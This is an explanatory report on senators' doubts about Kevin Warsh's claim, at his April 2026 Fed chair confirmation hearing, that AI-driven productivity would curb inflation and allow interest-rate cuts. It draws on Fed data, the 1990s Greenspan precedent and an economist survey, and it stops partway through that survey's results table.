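# Senators' Doubts About Kevin Warsh's AI Productivity Argument at His April 2026 Confirmation Hearing

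## The hearing and the economy in April 2026

On April 21, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Kevin Warsh, President Donald Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank. Warsh served on the Fed's board from 2006 to 2011, then worked with the investor Stanley Druckenmiller and lectured at Stanford. Before the hearing, he had argued that artificial intelligence would raise productivity enough to hold down inflation and leave room for lower interest rates. Senators of both parties told him they doubted it.

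### What the Fed does

The Fed's main tool is the policy rate, formally the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Other borrowing costs move with it to varying degrees. Credit card rates follow it closely, but mortgage rates depend more on the yield of ten-year Treasury notes, as Business Recorder noted in December 2025. That yield moves with investors' expectations for growth and inflation.

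When the Fed cuts the policy rate, borrowing gets cheaper, households and firms spend more, and firms hire to meet the extra demand. If customers want to buy more than firms can produce, prices rise. When the Fed raises the rate, loans cost more, people put off buying, and firms that sell less have less room to raise prices and less reason to hire. Senator Chris Van Hollen read Warsh a similar description by Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014. Warsh said he "generally" agreed with it, according to Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*.

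Warsh told the committee that a rate decision reaches the wider economy six, nine or twelve months later, so the Fed has to set rates for an economy it can only forecast. A claim about future productivity can therefore matter to a current vote on rates.

Congress gave the Fed two goals, stable prices and maximum employment, known as its dual mandate. The Fed defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year over the longer run, but it has no fixed number for maximum employment. The goals can conflict because the Fed raises interest rates to reduce inflation and lowers them to support hiring.

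The Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC, votes on the policy rate. Its 12 voters are the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed and four of the other 11 regional bank presidents, who take turns. The chair runs the meetings and speaks for the committee but has only one vote. Senator Thom Tillis reminded Warsh at the hearing that he would have 11 other people to convince.

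The Fed's second tool is its balance sheet, the roughly $6.7 trillion of mostly government and mortgage bonds that it owns. Buying bonds tends to push long-term interest rates down, and shrinking the holdings tends to push them up. Warsh wanted a smaller balance sheet, which gave him an argument for a lower policy rate that didn't depend on AI. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh would be one of the wealthiest Fed chairs ever*, quoted Yiming Ma of Columbia Business School, who said that a smaller balance sheet restrains inflation, so the Fed can set a lower rate. Ma added that the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

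### Potential output and the neutral rate

Potential output is the most the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The higher it is, the further the Fed can cut interest rates before inflation rises. Potential output grows when people work more hours or when labor productivity, output per hour worked, rises. If hours grow by half a percent a year and productivity by 2 percent, potential output grows by about 2.5 percent.

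The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. Suppose potential is 100 and the economy is producing 101. The gap is plus 1 percent, firms are bidding against each other for workers and materials, and the textbook advice is to raise interest rates. If potential is really 102, the gap is about minus 1 percent, and the advice is to lower them. Economists can't observe potential output directly, so they estimate it, and they often revise their estimates years later. Two officials can therefore see the same price and jobs figures and want different interest rates, with no quick way to settle who is right. Warsh told Van Hollen that he thought potential was "growing quite quickly".

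Economists also have to estimate the neutral rate, which is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. With the policy rate at about 3.6 percent and inflation at about 3 percent, the rate after inflation in April 2026 was roughly 0.6 percent. Whether that was slowing the economy depends on one's estimate of the neutral rate.

Disinflation, which can be confused with falling prices, means that prices rise more slowly. If inflation drops from 3 percent to 2 percent, groceries that cost $100 this year will cost $102 next year instead of $103. Warsh said prices had risen between 25 and 35 percent since early 2020, and disinflation would not reverse any of that increase. Senators spent much of the hearing describing the effect of higher prices on household budgets, while Warsh replied that the trend was improving, and both could be right.

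### The figures senators had before them

At its March 17 and 18 meeting, the last before the hearing, the FOMC left the policy rate in a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Its statement described inflation as "somewhat elevated," job gains as low, and the consequences of events in the Middle East as uncertain. Eleven of the twelve members voted for the decision, while Stephen Miran, a Trump appointee, wanted a quarter-point cut.

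Financial markets also expected little help for borrowers. According to the meeting minutes (Federal Reserve, 2026), futures prices did not fully reflect a rate cut until December, and options prices implied about a 30 percent chance of rate increases by early 2027. Market participants surveyed by the Fed expected more easing, with a median forecast of two quarter-point cuts in 2026.

The Fed's most closely watched inflation gauge is core PCE inflation, the rise in consumer prices excluding food and energy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, February 2026* (2026), published twelve days before the hearing, showed the latest reading at 3.0 percent over the year to February, one percentage point above the target. Including food and energy, inflation was 2.8 percent.

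Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, raised the 3 percent inflation figure with Warsh. He accepted the number but objected to the measure, calling the exclusion of food and energy a "rough swag", or crude guess, at the underlying trend. He preferred trimmed averages, which exclude the most extreme price changes wherever they occur. He said inflation on those measures was still not where it should be, but the trend was "quite favorable". Cortez Masto answered that people were suffering from high costs now and that she did not know how long it would take to prove his theory.

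The February figures came before the war with Iran had reached the gas pump. By April 10 crude oil had gone up by more than 30 percent, as The Daily Record's *Record surge in gas prices fuels consumer inflation in March* (2026) reported. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) showed gasoline up 21.2 percent in March alone, the largest monthly rise since the series began in 1967. Gasoline accounted for nearly three quarters of that month's increase in consumer prices. Annual inflation on this index went from 2.4 percent in February to 3.3 percent in March. Without food and energy it barely moved, from 2.5 to 2.6 percent. (The consumer price index and the PCE index give different weights to the things people buy, which is one reason why core inflation could look close to target on one and a point too high on the other.)

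Higher interest rates do not produce more oil, so central banks usually wait out an oil shock, provided that the price increase stays in fuel and does not spread to wages and other prices. Warsh made roughly this argument to Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, saying that a central bank can affect persistent price changes but not one-off ones. Waiting is riskier when inflation has already been above target for five years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh’s Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026) pointed out that if inflation picked up again, Warsh might have to raise rates, the opposite of what the president wanted.

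The labor market offered a better argument for a rate cut. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) showed that employers hired 4.8 million people in February, down from the month before. That was 3.1 percent of total employment, which Newsday described as the lowest rate since April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Treasury & Risk (2026) warned that higher oil prices could slow hiring further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) showed a gain of 178,000 jobs in March, after a loss of 133,000 in February, but 35,000 of the gain came from doctors' offices, where workers had returned from a strike. Total employment had hardly changed over the previous twelve months.

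Unemployment was 4.3 percent, compared with 4.2 percent a year earlier. It stayed nearly steady despite weak job growth because the labor force had not grown either, remaining at about 170 million, and an economy with few new workers needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Figures therefore supported both Senator Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, who cited almost zero job growth in 2025 as a sign of a weak economy, and Warsh, who replied that the economy was running "close to full employment".

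A policymaker who looked only at these numbers could defend holding the rate, or perhaps a small cut, but not a large one. Anyone who wanted a large cut needed a reason from outside the current data, such as a belief that potential output was about to rise much faster.

### Trump's demands and the Tillis hold

Trump repeatedly called for a large rate cut. In a December 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he asked for a rate of 1 percent and said that the next chair should take his views into account, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump wants next Fed chair to consult with him on interest rates*. Business Recorder called 1 percent a "crisis-level" rate and noted that not even Miran advocated anything near it. Later that month, Trump wrote on social media that anybody who disagreed with him would never be Fed chairman, Bloomberg reported in *Fed Should Lower Rates If the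 Market Does Well, Trump Says* (2025). In February, after picking Warsh, he told NBC News that a candidate who wanted to raise rates "would not have gotten the job", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Warsh Would've Lost Fed If He Pledged Rate Hike* (2026).

On the morning of the hearing, a CNBC interviewer asked Trump whether he would be disappointed if Warsh did not cut rates right away. "I would," he said. A few hours later, Warsh testified that Trump had never asked him to commit to any rate decision, and that he would not have agreed if asked. The Associated Press reported the two statements together.

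Fortune (2026) listed the main episodes of pressure on the Federal Reserve: Trump had threatened to fire Jerome Powell, the sitting chair; he had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the governors, whose case had gone to the Supreme Court; and the Justice Department had opened an investigation of Powell. Every Democrat on the committee had asked for a postponement so that senators could look into these matters first. In the Senate Banking Committee's *At Hearing, Warren Delivers Remarks on Kevin Warsh’s Nomination for Fed Chair* (2026), Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, calls Warsh the president's "sock puppet". Warsh denied being one when a Republican senator put the phrase to him.

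Powell's term as chair was due to end on May 15, which left the Senate less than four weeks to act on Warsh's nomination. At a confirmation hearing, senators question the nominee under oath, in this case for five minutes each. The committee later votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate, where a simple majority confirms. Senators may also submit written questions, known as questions for the record. They had until noon the day after the hearing to do so, and Warsh had until the afternoon of April 23 to answer.

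Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the obstacle to Warsh's nomination in the committee. Republicans held 13 of the 24 seats, so the vote would be tied if he joined the Democrats. Semafor's *Senators question Warsh’s case for rate cuts* (2026) reported that he would not vote to advance the nomination until the Justice Department dropped its investigation of Powell over the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. Tillis used his five minutes to defend the project and asked Warsh no questions. He said the work had run about $730 million over budget after inflation, and he blamed asbestos, a high water table and a 69 percent rise in input costs. He called Warsh's credentials "impeccable" and said he looked forward to voting for him once the investigation was over. Warsh eventually took office.

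### Who raised AI, and when

Most of the session was about independence and ethics, including a long dispute over Warsh's undisclosed investments. The exchanges about AI take up about nine minutes of the nearly two-and-a-half-hour transcript, counting from each senator's first direct question or remark on the subject.

Some Democrats found it hard to separate Warsh's independence from his AI argument. Van Hollen complained that Warsh had worried about inflation after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment was severe, but now favored lower rates when prices were too high. He said Warsh's views had "flipped to conform" with the president's. If that was right, Warsh was using AI to justify a conclusion he had reached on other grounds. Warsh later told a friendlier senator that his opinions change when the facts change. The suspicion is reasonable given what Trump had said in public. Whether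 the economic argument is correct is a separate question, and a Republican who had no complaint about Warsh's independence also doubted it.

Seven senators brought up AI, in this order:

| Time into transcript | Senator | Party and state | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:27 | Tim Scott, committee chairman | Republican, South Carolina | Production may rise while employment stays flat |
| 1:05 | Chris Van Hollen | Democrat, Maryland | Whether AI could justify a policy rate of 1 percent or less by the end of 2026 |
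| 1:10 | John Kennedy | Republican, Louisiana | Whether the talk of productivity is hype |
| 1:56 | Pete Ricketts | Republican, Nebraska | The danger to banks from AI models that find security flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos |
| 2:10 | Lisa Blunt Rochester | Democrat, Delaware | What happens to policy if the productivity gains do not arrive as expected |
| 2:13 | Kevin Cramer | Republican, North Dakota | A joke that an AI chair would be neutral |
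| 2:26 | Bernie Moreno | Republican, Ohio | A possible shock to entry-level white-collar jobs |

Scott said in his opening remarks that his colleagues should discuss AI, but he asked no questions about it himself. Kennedy spoke directly after Van Hollen, so the two bluntest challenges to Warsh's reasoning, one from each party, came within about six minutes of each other. Warsh also brought up AI in answers to three other Republicans, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and Jim Banks of Indiana, but none of them followed up on it.

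## Warsh's case that AI would lower inflation

### What Warsh said before the hearing

In *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, published in the Wall Street Journal on November 16, Warsh (2025) predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". Trump chose him eleven weeks later. Warsh told the Fed to discard its forecast of weak growth and inflation "40% above target", or 2.8 percent. He discussed the link between AI and inflation in a single sentence, without estimating the size of the effect or saying when it would occur. Much of the rest of the article was about the Fed's past mistakes, bank regulation and the merits of Trump's economic policies.

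Warsh wrote that one extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would double living standards within a generation. That holds if growth starts from about 2 percent, because output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent a year, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. The extra point alone would leave people a little over a quarter better off after 25 years than they would have been without it.

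In a July 2025 interview, Warsh called AI an opportunity and worried that the Fed could not see it, according to investingLive (2025). He also described a first rate cut as a step toward "regime change" at the central bank. In October 2024, however, he was "puzzled" by a half-point cut from 5.3 percent when core PCE inflation was 2.7 percent, according to Employ America, a policy group that opposed his nomination. By November 2025, the rate was down to 3.9 percent, core inflation was up to 2.9 percent, and he wanted lower rates. Employ America concluded that only the president had clearly changed. A productivity boom is the best economic reason for such a reversal, but ChatGPT had already been out for nearly two years in October 2024.

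At the hearing, Senator Blunt Rochester read three of Warsh's phrases back to him. Two come from an interview he gave on December 4, 2025 to Sadi Khan, chief executive of the financial technology company Aven Financial. He told Khan that AI was "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes, past, present, and future" (GlobeSt, 2026). He also said AI could prove "structurally disinflationary", as the internet had been, according to *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026). "Structurally" implies lasting downward pressure on inflation rather than a single drop in some prices.

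The third phrase, that central bankers "must make a bet", is harder to attribute to him. Blunt Rochester gave no source for it, and it isn't in the Journal article. Warsh did not dispute it at the hearing but used milder words, saying that the Fed had to make "informed judgments" because its decisions take so long to work. Still, "bet" is a fair description of setting rates based on a boom that the statistics do not yet show. Six months later, Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, also called the thesis "fundamentally a long-run bet".

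### From AI to the policy rate

Warsh's article leaves out the steps between a firm buying AI software and the Fed cutting rates. Standard economics fills them in as follows:

1. Firms adopt AI widely and reorganize work around it. (Empirical claim.)
2. Output per hour grows faster across the whole economy, and not just in a few industries. (Empirical claim.)
3. Wages do not speed up by as much as productivity, so unit labor cost, the labor cost of each unit of output, grows more slowly. (Empirical claim.)
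4. Competition makes firms pass the saving on to customers instead of keeping it as profit. (Empirical claim.)
5. AI adds more to what the economy can produce than to what people and firms want to buy. (Empirical claim.)
6. The Fed should act on a forecast of all this before the official statistics confirm it. (Policy judgment.)
7. The Fed should respond by cutting the policy rate, instead of holding it and letting inflation fall. (Policy judgment.)

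Unit labor cost grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and makes 20 units in that hour, for a labor cost of $2 per unit. A year later, the wage has risen 4 percent, to $41.60. If productivity has grown 2 percent, the worker makes 20.4 units an hour, and the labor cost per unit rises 2 percent, to $2.04. If productivity has grown 3 percent, the worker makes 20.6 units an hour, and the same raise increases the labor cost per unit by only 1 percent, to $2.02.

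One extra point of productivity growth therefore takes one point off the growth of unit labor cost. This is appealing because core inflation was one point above the Fed's target in April 2026. But labor is only part of firms' costs. If it makes up 60 percent of them, and other costs keep rising as before, inflation falls by 0.6 points. Bringing inflation down to the target would then take about 1.7 points of extra productivity growth.

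The argument is weakest on pay. "Productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains," Warsh told Khan, and his article promised large increases in real take-home pay. If wage growth in the example rises from 4 to 5 percent along with productivity, unit labor cost again grows by 2 percent and the disinflation disappears. Lower inflation and higher real pay are compatible if raises come late, or if workers gain mainly because prices rise more slowly while their raises stay the same, but Warsh didn't say which he expected.

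Building and powering data centers for AI also adds to demand. David Doyle of Macquarie, an investment bank, took Warsh's testimony to mean that supply would grow faster than demand, lowering inflation, according to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’* (2026). But Doyle also saw evidence against this, since demand from AI firms was already pushing up the prices of technology goods.

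Someone can accept all five empirical claims and still reject a rate cut. With inflation at 3 percent, a central bank could use cheaper production to get back to 2 percent and leave the policy rate alone. Judy Shelton, whom Trump once picked for the Fed's board, preferred a cut. She told the news service MNI that a supply boom would let inflation ease and give the Fed room to keep lowering rates, according to Nicolaci da Costa's *Warsh Fed Will See Room For Rate Cuts*. The Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* attributes a bolder position to Warsh, that the Fed may have to lower rates in anticipation of the boom. Few of the academic economists surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to lower inflation by much. Another objection, a theoretical one, is that a productivity boom raises the neutral rate, which would call for a higher policy rate.

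### Greenspan and the computer boom

Warsh cited Alan Greenspan, Fed chair from 1987 to 2006, as a central banker who didn't wait for the statistics. He told Khan that Greenspan had relied on "anecdotes and rather esoteric data" to decide that rates didn't need to rise, and that the country got a stronger economy and more stable prices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also invoked Greenspan, saying in January that Trump wanted a chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind" (Wiseman, 2026, *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*).

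In mid-1996, the textbook advice was to raise interest rates. The policy rate was 5.25 percent and unemployment was falling below 5.5 percent. Fed staff thought inflation would start to rise once unemployment fell below a threshold between 5.5 and 6 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Consumer prices were rising 3.2 percent a year, up from 2.5 percent in 1995, though some analysts blamed food and energy prices.

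Greenspan was puzzled that wages were rising and inflation was not. Faster productivity growth would have explained it, but the official figures showed none. According to Wiseman, he had his staff go through decades of data, which showed productivity at service firms, from retailers to legal practices, falling for years. These firms had spent heavily on technology and faced fierce competition, so Greenspan decided the figures had to be wrong. He also believed workers were holding back their wage demands for fear of losing their jobs to automation. If so, pay would not immediately rise to match faster productivity growth, and unit labor costs would grow more slowly.

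A "substantial minority" of the FOMC still wanted a higher rate. Accounts usually count Janet Yellen, who later chaired the Fed, among Greenspan's opponents. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) list her among the members present on September 24, when the committee left the rate at 5.25 percent. Many economists thought this reckless because they saw all the classic signs of an inflationary buildup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance*.

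Later revisions to the data supported Greenspan's view. The table combines figures from the St. Louis Fed with those in The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026).

| Growth in output per hour | Early figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter of 1995 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 1996 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Yearly average, 1989 to 1995 | 0.89% | 1.51% |

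The early figures showed productivity growth collapsing in a year when the revised figures show it sped up. The 0.4 percent figure came out after the September meeting, so it would have made Greenspan's position look worse. Part of the revision came from a change in 1999, when government statisticians began counting firms' spending on software as investment. This raised measured output but left hours worked unchanged.

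Greenspan claimed that the statistics understated past productivity and that a boom was under way. The revised average for productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 is still only 1.5 percent, too low to count as a boom. Most of the gains came later. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, dates the boom from about 1996 and says that it lasted roughly eight years, with productivity growing by 3.6 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent before. The economy grew by more than 4 percent each year from 1997 through 2000. Unemployment fell to 3.8 percent in April 2000, and inflation stayed below 2 percent for 17 months in a row between 1997 and 1999.

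Warsh's description of the method was fair. Anderson and Kliesen (2012), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions*, found that Fed officials first formed their impressions from anecdotes, then came to distrust the data and forecasts, and only later saw the revisions. But a single success is limited evidence. In the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) recalled that Fed officials in the 1970s overestimated productivity growth, blamed inflation on oil shocks and let it become entrenched. Ending it took a severe recession. Oil prices were also rising in April 2026.

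### What the Fed did with rates in the 1990s

Greenspan's view of productivity persuaded the Fed to leave rates alone, but not to cut them. In March 1997 the FOMC raised the policy rate by a quarter point, to 5.5 percent, because strong demand was adding to the risk of inflation. It then held the rate there while inflation fell, so the inflation-adjusted rate rose to around 3 percent. The Fed cut rates in late 1998 to calm financial markets after Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, collapsed. Productivity played little part in that decision.

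Less than a year later the Fed reversed course, raising the policy rate from 4.75 percent in mid-1999 to 6.5 percent in 2000. Computers were still raising productivity, but Greenspan and his colleagues had grown worried about the stock market boom that came with them. They feared that people who had made money on technology shares were spending it faster than the economy could produce goods and services.

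Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, complained that Warsh and Bessent talked only about the "dovish 1995/96 version of Greenspan" and forgot the one who raised rates, Wiseman reports. (Doves favor lower interest rates.) Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, objected that Greenspan had been asking whether the Fed could avoid raising rates, and that nobody was proposing to cut them because productivity was growing faster. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics agreed that spotting the boom early had helped the Fed hold off on increases in the 1990s, but said this didn't justify cutting rates so far that they would stimulate the economy.

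Warsh's supporters can cite a Fed policymaker's later account of the period. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) quotes the official as saying that productivity had allowed the Fed to be "much more accommodative" toward growth than would have seemed prudent based on past experience. In practice, though, that meant fewer rate increases than the old rules called for.

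The level of rates is an even bigger problem for the comparison. In April 2026 the policy rate was only about 0.6 percent after inflation, compared with 3 percent in 1997. With core inflation at 3 percent, matching the 1997 level would have required a policy rate of about 6 percent. Klein concludes that repeating Greenspan's policy would mean a big increase. He also suspects that even Greenspan's rates were too low and helped to cause the housing bubble that followed. In Warsh's favor, the St. Louis Fed notes that economists' estimates of the neutral rate are generally lower now than they were for the 1990s, so a given rate may restrain the economy more than it did then. That narrows the gap, but the neutral rate would have to have fallen by more than two percentage points for policy in 2026 to be as tight as Greenspan's.

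Greenspan also had help that Warsh would not have. In the late 1990s the federal government ran budget surpluses, trade barriers were falling and immigration was surging. Musalem also cites lower military spending after the Cold War and a recession in Asia that lowered commodity prices. By 2026 the government was running large deficits, and Trump had raised tariffs and cracked down on immigration. The favorable conditions of the 1990s probably account for some of the low inflation that Warsh credited to Greenspan's judgment about computers.

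Goolsbee framed the comparison more generously in May 2026, asking whether the AI boom was at a point like 1995 or 1999. Axios reported that if it was like 1995, there would be more room for lower rates, and if it was like 1999, the Fed should be on high alert for inflation. It looked closer to 1999, because technology shares were soaring and firms were racing to build data centers. The 1990s give Warsh a good reason not to raise rates merely because the economy is growing fast, but very little support for cutting them with inflation at 3 percent.

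Warsh would also have to persuade the committee. Jon Faust, a former adviser to Powell, told Fortune (2026) that Greenspan had been chair for years and had built up support before he won the argument in 1996. Faust said Warsh would arrive with "essentially none of the gravitas that Greenspan had" and under suspicion because of Trump's demands.

### Money, government spending and the balance sheet

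Warsh generally blames inflation on the central bank and government spending, and technology has little part in his account. He studied under the economist Milton Friedman, who held that inflation always comes from too much money. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), Warsh said inflation "is a choice" made by the central bank. In his Journal article he blamed it on a government that "spends too much and prints too much". He told the Fed to abandon the "dogma" that inflation comes from the economy growing too much and workers earning too much.

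Warsh needs to reject that dogma, because otherwise an AI boom that raised growth and pay would look like a reason to raise interest rates. But rejecting it also weakens the argument from unit labor cost. If paying workers more does not cause inflation, it is hard to see why a lower labor cost per unit should reduce it.

Friedman's own framework can support the argument that AI would lower inflation. It starts from the equation MV = PQ, in which M is the amount of money, V is how often people spend it in a year, P is the price level and Q is output. If V is steady, inflation is roughly the growth of money minus the growth of output. With money growing by 5 percent a year and output by 2 percent, inflation is 3 percent. If AI lifts output growth to 3 percent, inflation falls to 2 percent whatever happens to wages, provided money growth stays at 5 percent. But a lower policy rate encourages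 people to borrow, and banks create money when they lend, so a rate cut could speed up money growth and offset AI's effect on inflation.

Warsh's distinction between persistent and one-off price changes also applies to AI. If AI lowers a firm's production costs once, the price of its product drops and then stops falling. For AI to keep inflation down, productivity growth has to stay higher year after year.

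His views on government spending are harder to reconcile with a rate cut. In 2025 he accused the Fed of having "contributed to an explosion of federal spending" by keeping interest rates low for years. Michigan Public's *Trump taps Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve* (2026) noted that this seemed at odds with Trump's wish for lower rates, which would make it cheaper for the government to run trillion-dollar deficits. If Warsh is right about what causes inflation, those deficits would work against AI's downward pressure on it.

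Warsh also argued for a smaller balance sheet in his Journal article, writing that the Fed could shrink its bond holdings significantly and that the "largesse can be redeployed in the form of lower interest rates" for households and smaller businesses. At the hearing he said that buying bonds works partly by raising the prices of financial assets, so it mostly helps people who own them. He thought interest rates were a fairer tool in normal times.

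This argument does not depend on AI, so a rate cut under Warsh would not by itself show that he was acting on his view of the technology. Home buyers might gain little from the exchange, since a smaller balance sheet tends to push up the long-term yields that mortgage rates follow.

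## Van Hollen: could AI justify a rate of 1 percent by the end of 2026?

Chris Van Hollen questioned Warsh for about six minutes, mostly on matters other than AI. He began by saying that Warsh had been wrong to worry about inflation after the 2008 crisis and had since "swung 180 degrees" toward the lower rates the president wanted.

The Roosevelt Institute makes a similar criticism in economic terms. It argues that Warsh and other inflation hawks failed to allow for a neutral rate that was falling for much of this century, so the policies they recommended would have been far too tight. After the hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked Warsh in writing why he favored rate cuts now but not when he was a governor. By her figures, core inflation had averaged about 1.8 percent during his time as governor and was now 2.8 percent. A productivity boom would have been the natural reply, but in the Senate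 Banking Committee's *Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh*, he cited the Fed's two goals and the need for better data, and did not mention AI.

### Bernanke's description and Warsh's reply

Van Hollen then read a short account of how the Fed uses interest rates, taken from *Five Questions about the Federal Reserve and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke's 2012 speech to a business audience in Indianapolis. He shortened the passage and added his own comment that rate cuts support the economy but can lead to higher inflation. Bernanke didn't quite say this in the passage, but it follows from what he said.

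The rest of the speech is less helpful to him. The policy rate had been near zero for almost four years, and Bernanke said that low rates had not led to higher inflation. Unemployment was 8.1 percent, so firms could hire more workers without bidding up wages. Whether a rate of 1 percent pushes up prices depends on how much spare capacity the economy has.

Warsh agreed "generally" with Bernanke, but said that the supply side of the economy was changing dramatically and that the real question was the economy's potential. He thought potential was growing quickly, which made the Fed's decision "a difficult one".

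This was Warsh's best answer in the exchange, and there was some evidence for it. Equitable Growth's *What is the relationship between inflation, interest rates, and economic growth*, a brief otherwise very critical of him, puts labor productivity growth over the latest year at 2.5 percent. Growth in hours worked also adds to economic growth, and the Fed thought the economy could grow by only about 1.8 percent a year without pushing up inflation. But one year of strong productivity growth can be a random fluctuation. Warsh also gave no estimate of how fast the economy could safely grow, so his answer could support a quarter-point cut or a cut to 1 percent.

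### The question about a cut to 1 percent

Van Hollen said Trump wanted a rate of 1 percent or lower by the end of the year. He asked Warsh whether, in an economy with decent growth and no recession, a cut in the central bank's rate from 3.5 percent to 1 percent or lower wouldn't typically push prices up.

Most economists would expect a cut to 1 percent to raise inflation, because the extra demand would push up wages and prices, as Marketplace (2025) explained. Daryl Fairweather, chief economist at the property company Redfin, told Marketplace that mortgages could even get more expensive, because investors who expect inflation demand higher yields on long-term debt. Equitable Growth adds that extra demand probably raises inflation more when unemployment is already low, as it was in April 2026. One respondent to a Duke University survey (2025) thought a move toward the cuts Trump wanted would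 bring "significantly higher growth and inflation". A Wall Street analyst told Fortune (2025) that the idea was "so ludicrous" that nobody needed to take it too seriously.

The economist Yeva Nersisyan told ABC News that a rate of 1 percent was not a bad idea, though for reasons unrelated to AI (Good Morning America, 2026). She doubted that interest rates address the causes of inflation at all, and thought that high rates might only slow the job market. Van Hollen started to say that "almost every economist" would expect higher prices, but corrected himself to "most economists", which was more accurate because some economists disagree.

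Warsh did not answer yes or no. He first said he didn't believe in forward guidance, the practice of telling the public where the central bank expects to set rates. Van Hollen replied that he was asking how Warsh thought about the economy, and that the decision itself would be up to Warsh. Treasury & Risk (2026) wrote that Warsh "dodged", but it described the question as whether he agreed with Trump's call for 1 percent. A nominee might reasonably decline to answer that, but Van Hollen's question was closer to a test of his economic reasoning. Warsh gave the same reply even when Senator Raphael Warnock asked him in writing whether he saw any risk of a global recession, saying he didn't generally believe in forward guidance "as currently practiced".

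When Van Hollen repeated the question, Warsh said the Fed had two tools, interest rates and the balance sheet, and that it was hard to discuss one without the other. This was a better reason, since shrinking the balance sheet would offset some of the inflation from cutting rates. But Warsh also told the committee that shrinking it would take time and that the Fed would have to signal any reduction well in advance. A reduction that slow could hardly offset a cut of two and a half points by December.

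In a written follow-up, Van Hollen asked Warsh to identify the "causal mechanisms" by which a smaller balance sheet would lower interest rates. Warsh named none, and wrote that interest rates should be the Fed's primary tool and that a permanently large balance sheet encroaches on fiscal policy.

Warsh may have been about to give a direct answer at the hearing. After the remark about two tools, he began, "But generally...", and Van Hollen talked over him. Warsh gave his last reason, the delay before a rate change affects the economy, after Van Hollen's time had run out.

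### What Van Hollen called implausible

Van Hollen used the interruption to bring up AI. His wording is tangled in the transcript, but the meaning is clear enough. He found it "just implausible to suggest that by the end of this year" AI would raise productivity enough for the Fed to cut its rate below 1 percent without likely raising prices.

Semafor shortened this to "I find it just implausible" and presented it as a judgment on Warsh's argument that an AI boom could clear the way for rate cuts. Van Hollen's claim was much narrower. He found it implausible that AI could justify lowering the rate by at least two and a half points, to 1 percent, within eight months. Someone who expects AI to hold down inflation throughout the 2030s could agree with him.

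Van Hollen and Warsh do not clearly disagree about whether AI could justify a rate of 1 percent by the end of 2026. Nothing Warsh said in the exchange commits him to that rate or to a productivity boom by December.

Van Hollen and Warsh probably did disagree about smaller cuts. Van Hollen introduced his remark by quoting a Financial Times headline that economists reject Warsh's claim that the AI boom will enable rate cuts. The headline didn't mention 1 percent or the end of the year, so Semafor may have been right about what Van Hollen thought. But he addressed only the extreme case, which let Warsh avoid the harder question of whether AI would justify a cut of half a point. In a February Reuters poll, most forecasters expected at least two cuts in 2026, according to Kitco's *Fed to hold rates through May, but Warsh may be too loose* (2026). Two quarter-point cuts would have totaled half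 a point and left the rate a little above 3 percent.

Van Hollen didn't pursue AI after the hearing. His written questions mention neither AI nor a 1 percent rate, and several are about pressure from the president. Eight days after the hearing, he and seven other Democrats wrote to Warsh about apparent contradictions between Warsh's testimony and Trump's account of his support for rate cuts, according to the Office of Senator Angela Alsobrooks (2026). In July he asked Warsh about his contacts with Trump, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). Van Hollen seems to have treated the implausibility of a 1 percent rate mainly as evidence that Warsh would not contradict the president.

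### The survey behind the headline

The headline came from a poll of academic economists that the University of Chicago's Clark Center for Global Markets and the Financial Times ran in early February, days after Trump chose Warsh. Clark Center's *FTxBooth* (2026) calls it a snap poll on the nominee's stated positions. The panel included Jason Furman and Karen Dynan of Harvard and Janice Eberly of Northwestern.

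The first question on the Clark Center's (2026) results sheet was how the AI boom was likely to affect PCE inflation over the following two years. Forty-five economists answered. The number who gave each answer can be calculated from the percentages GlobeSt reported.

| Expected effect on PCE inflation | Share | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 0.2 points | 13% | 6 |
| Effect of 0.2 points or less | 58% | 26 |
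| Rise of up to 0.5 points | 24% | 11 |
| Rise of 0.5 points or more | 4% | 2 |

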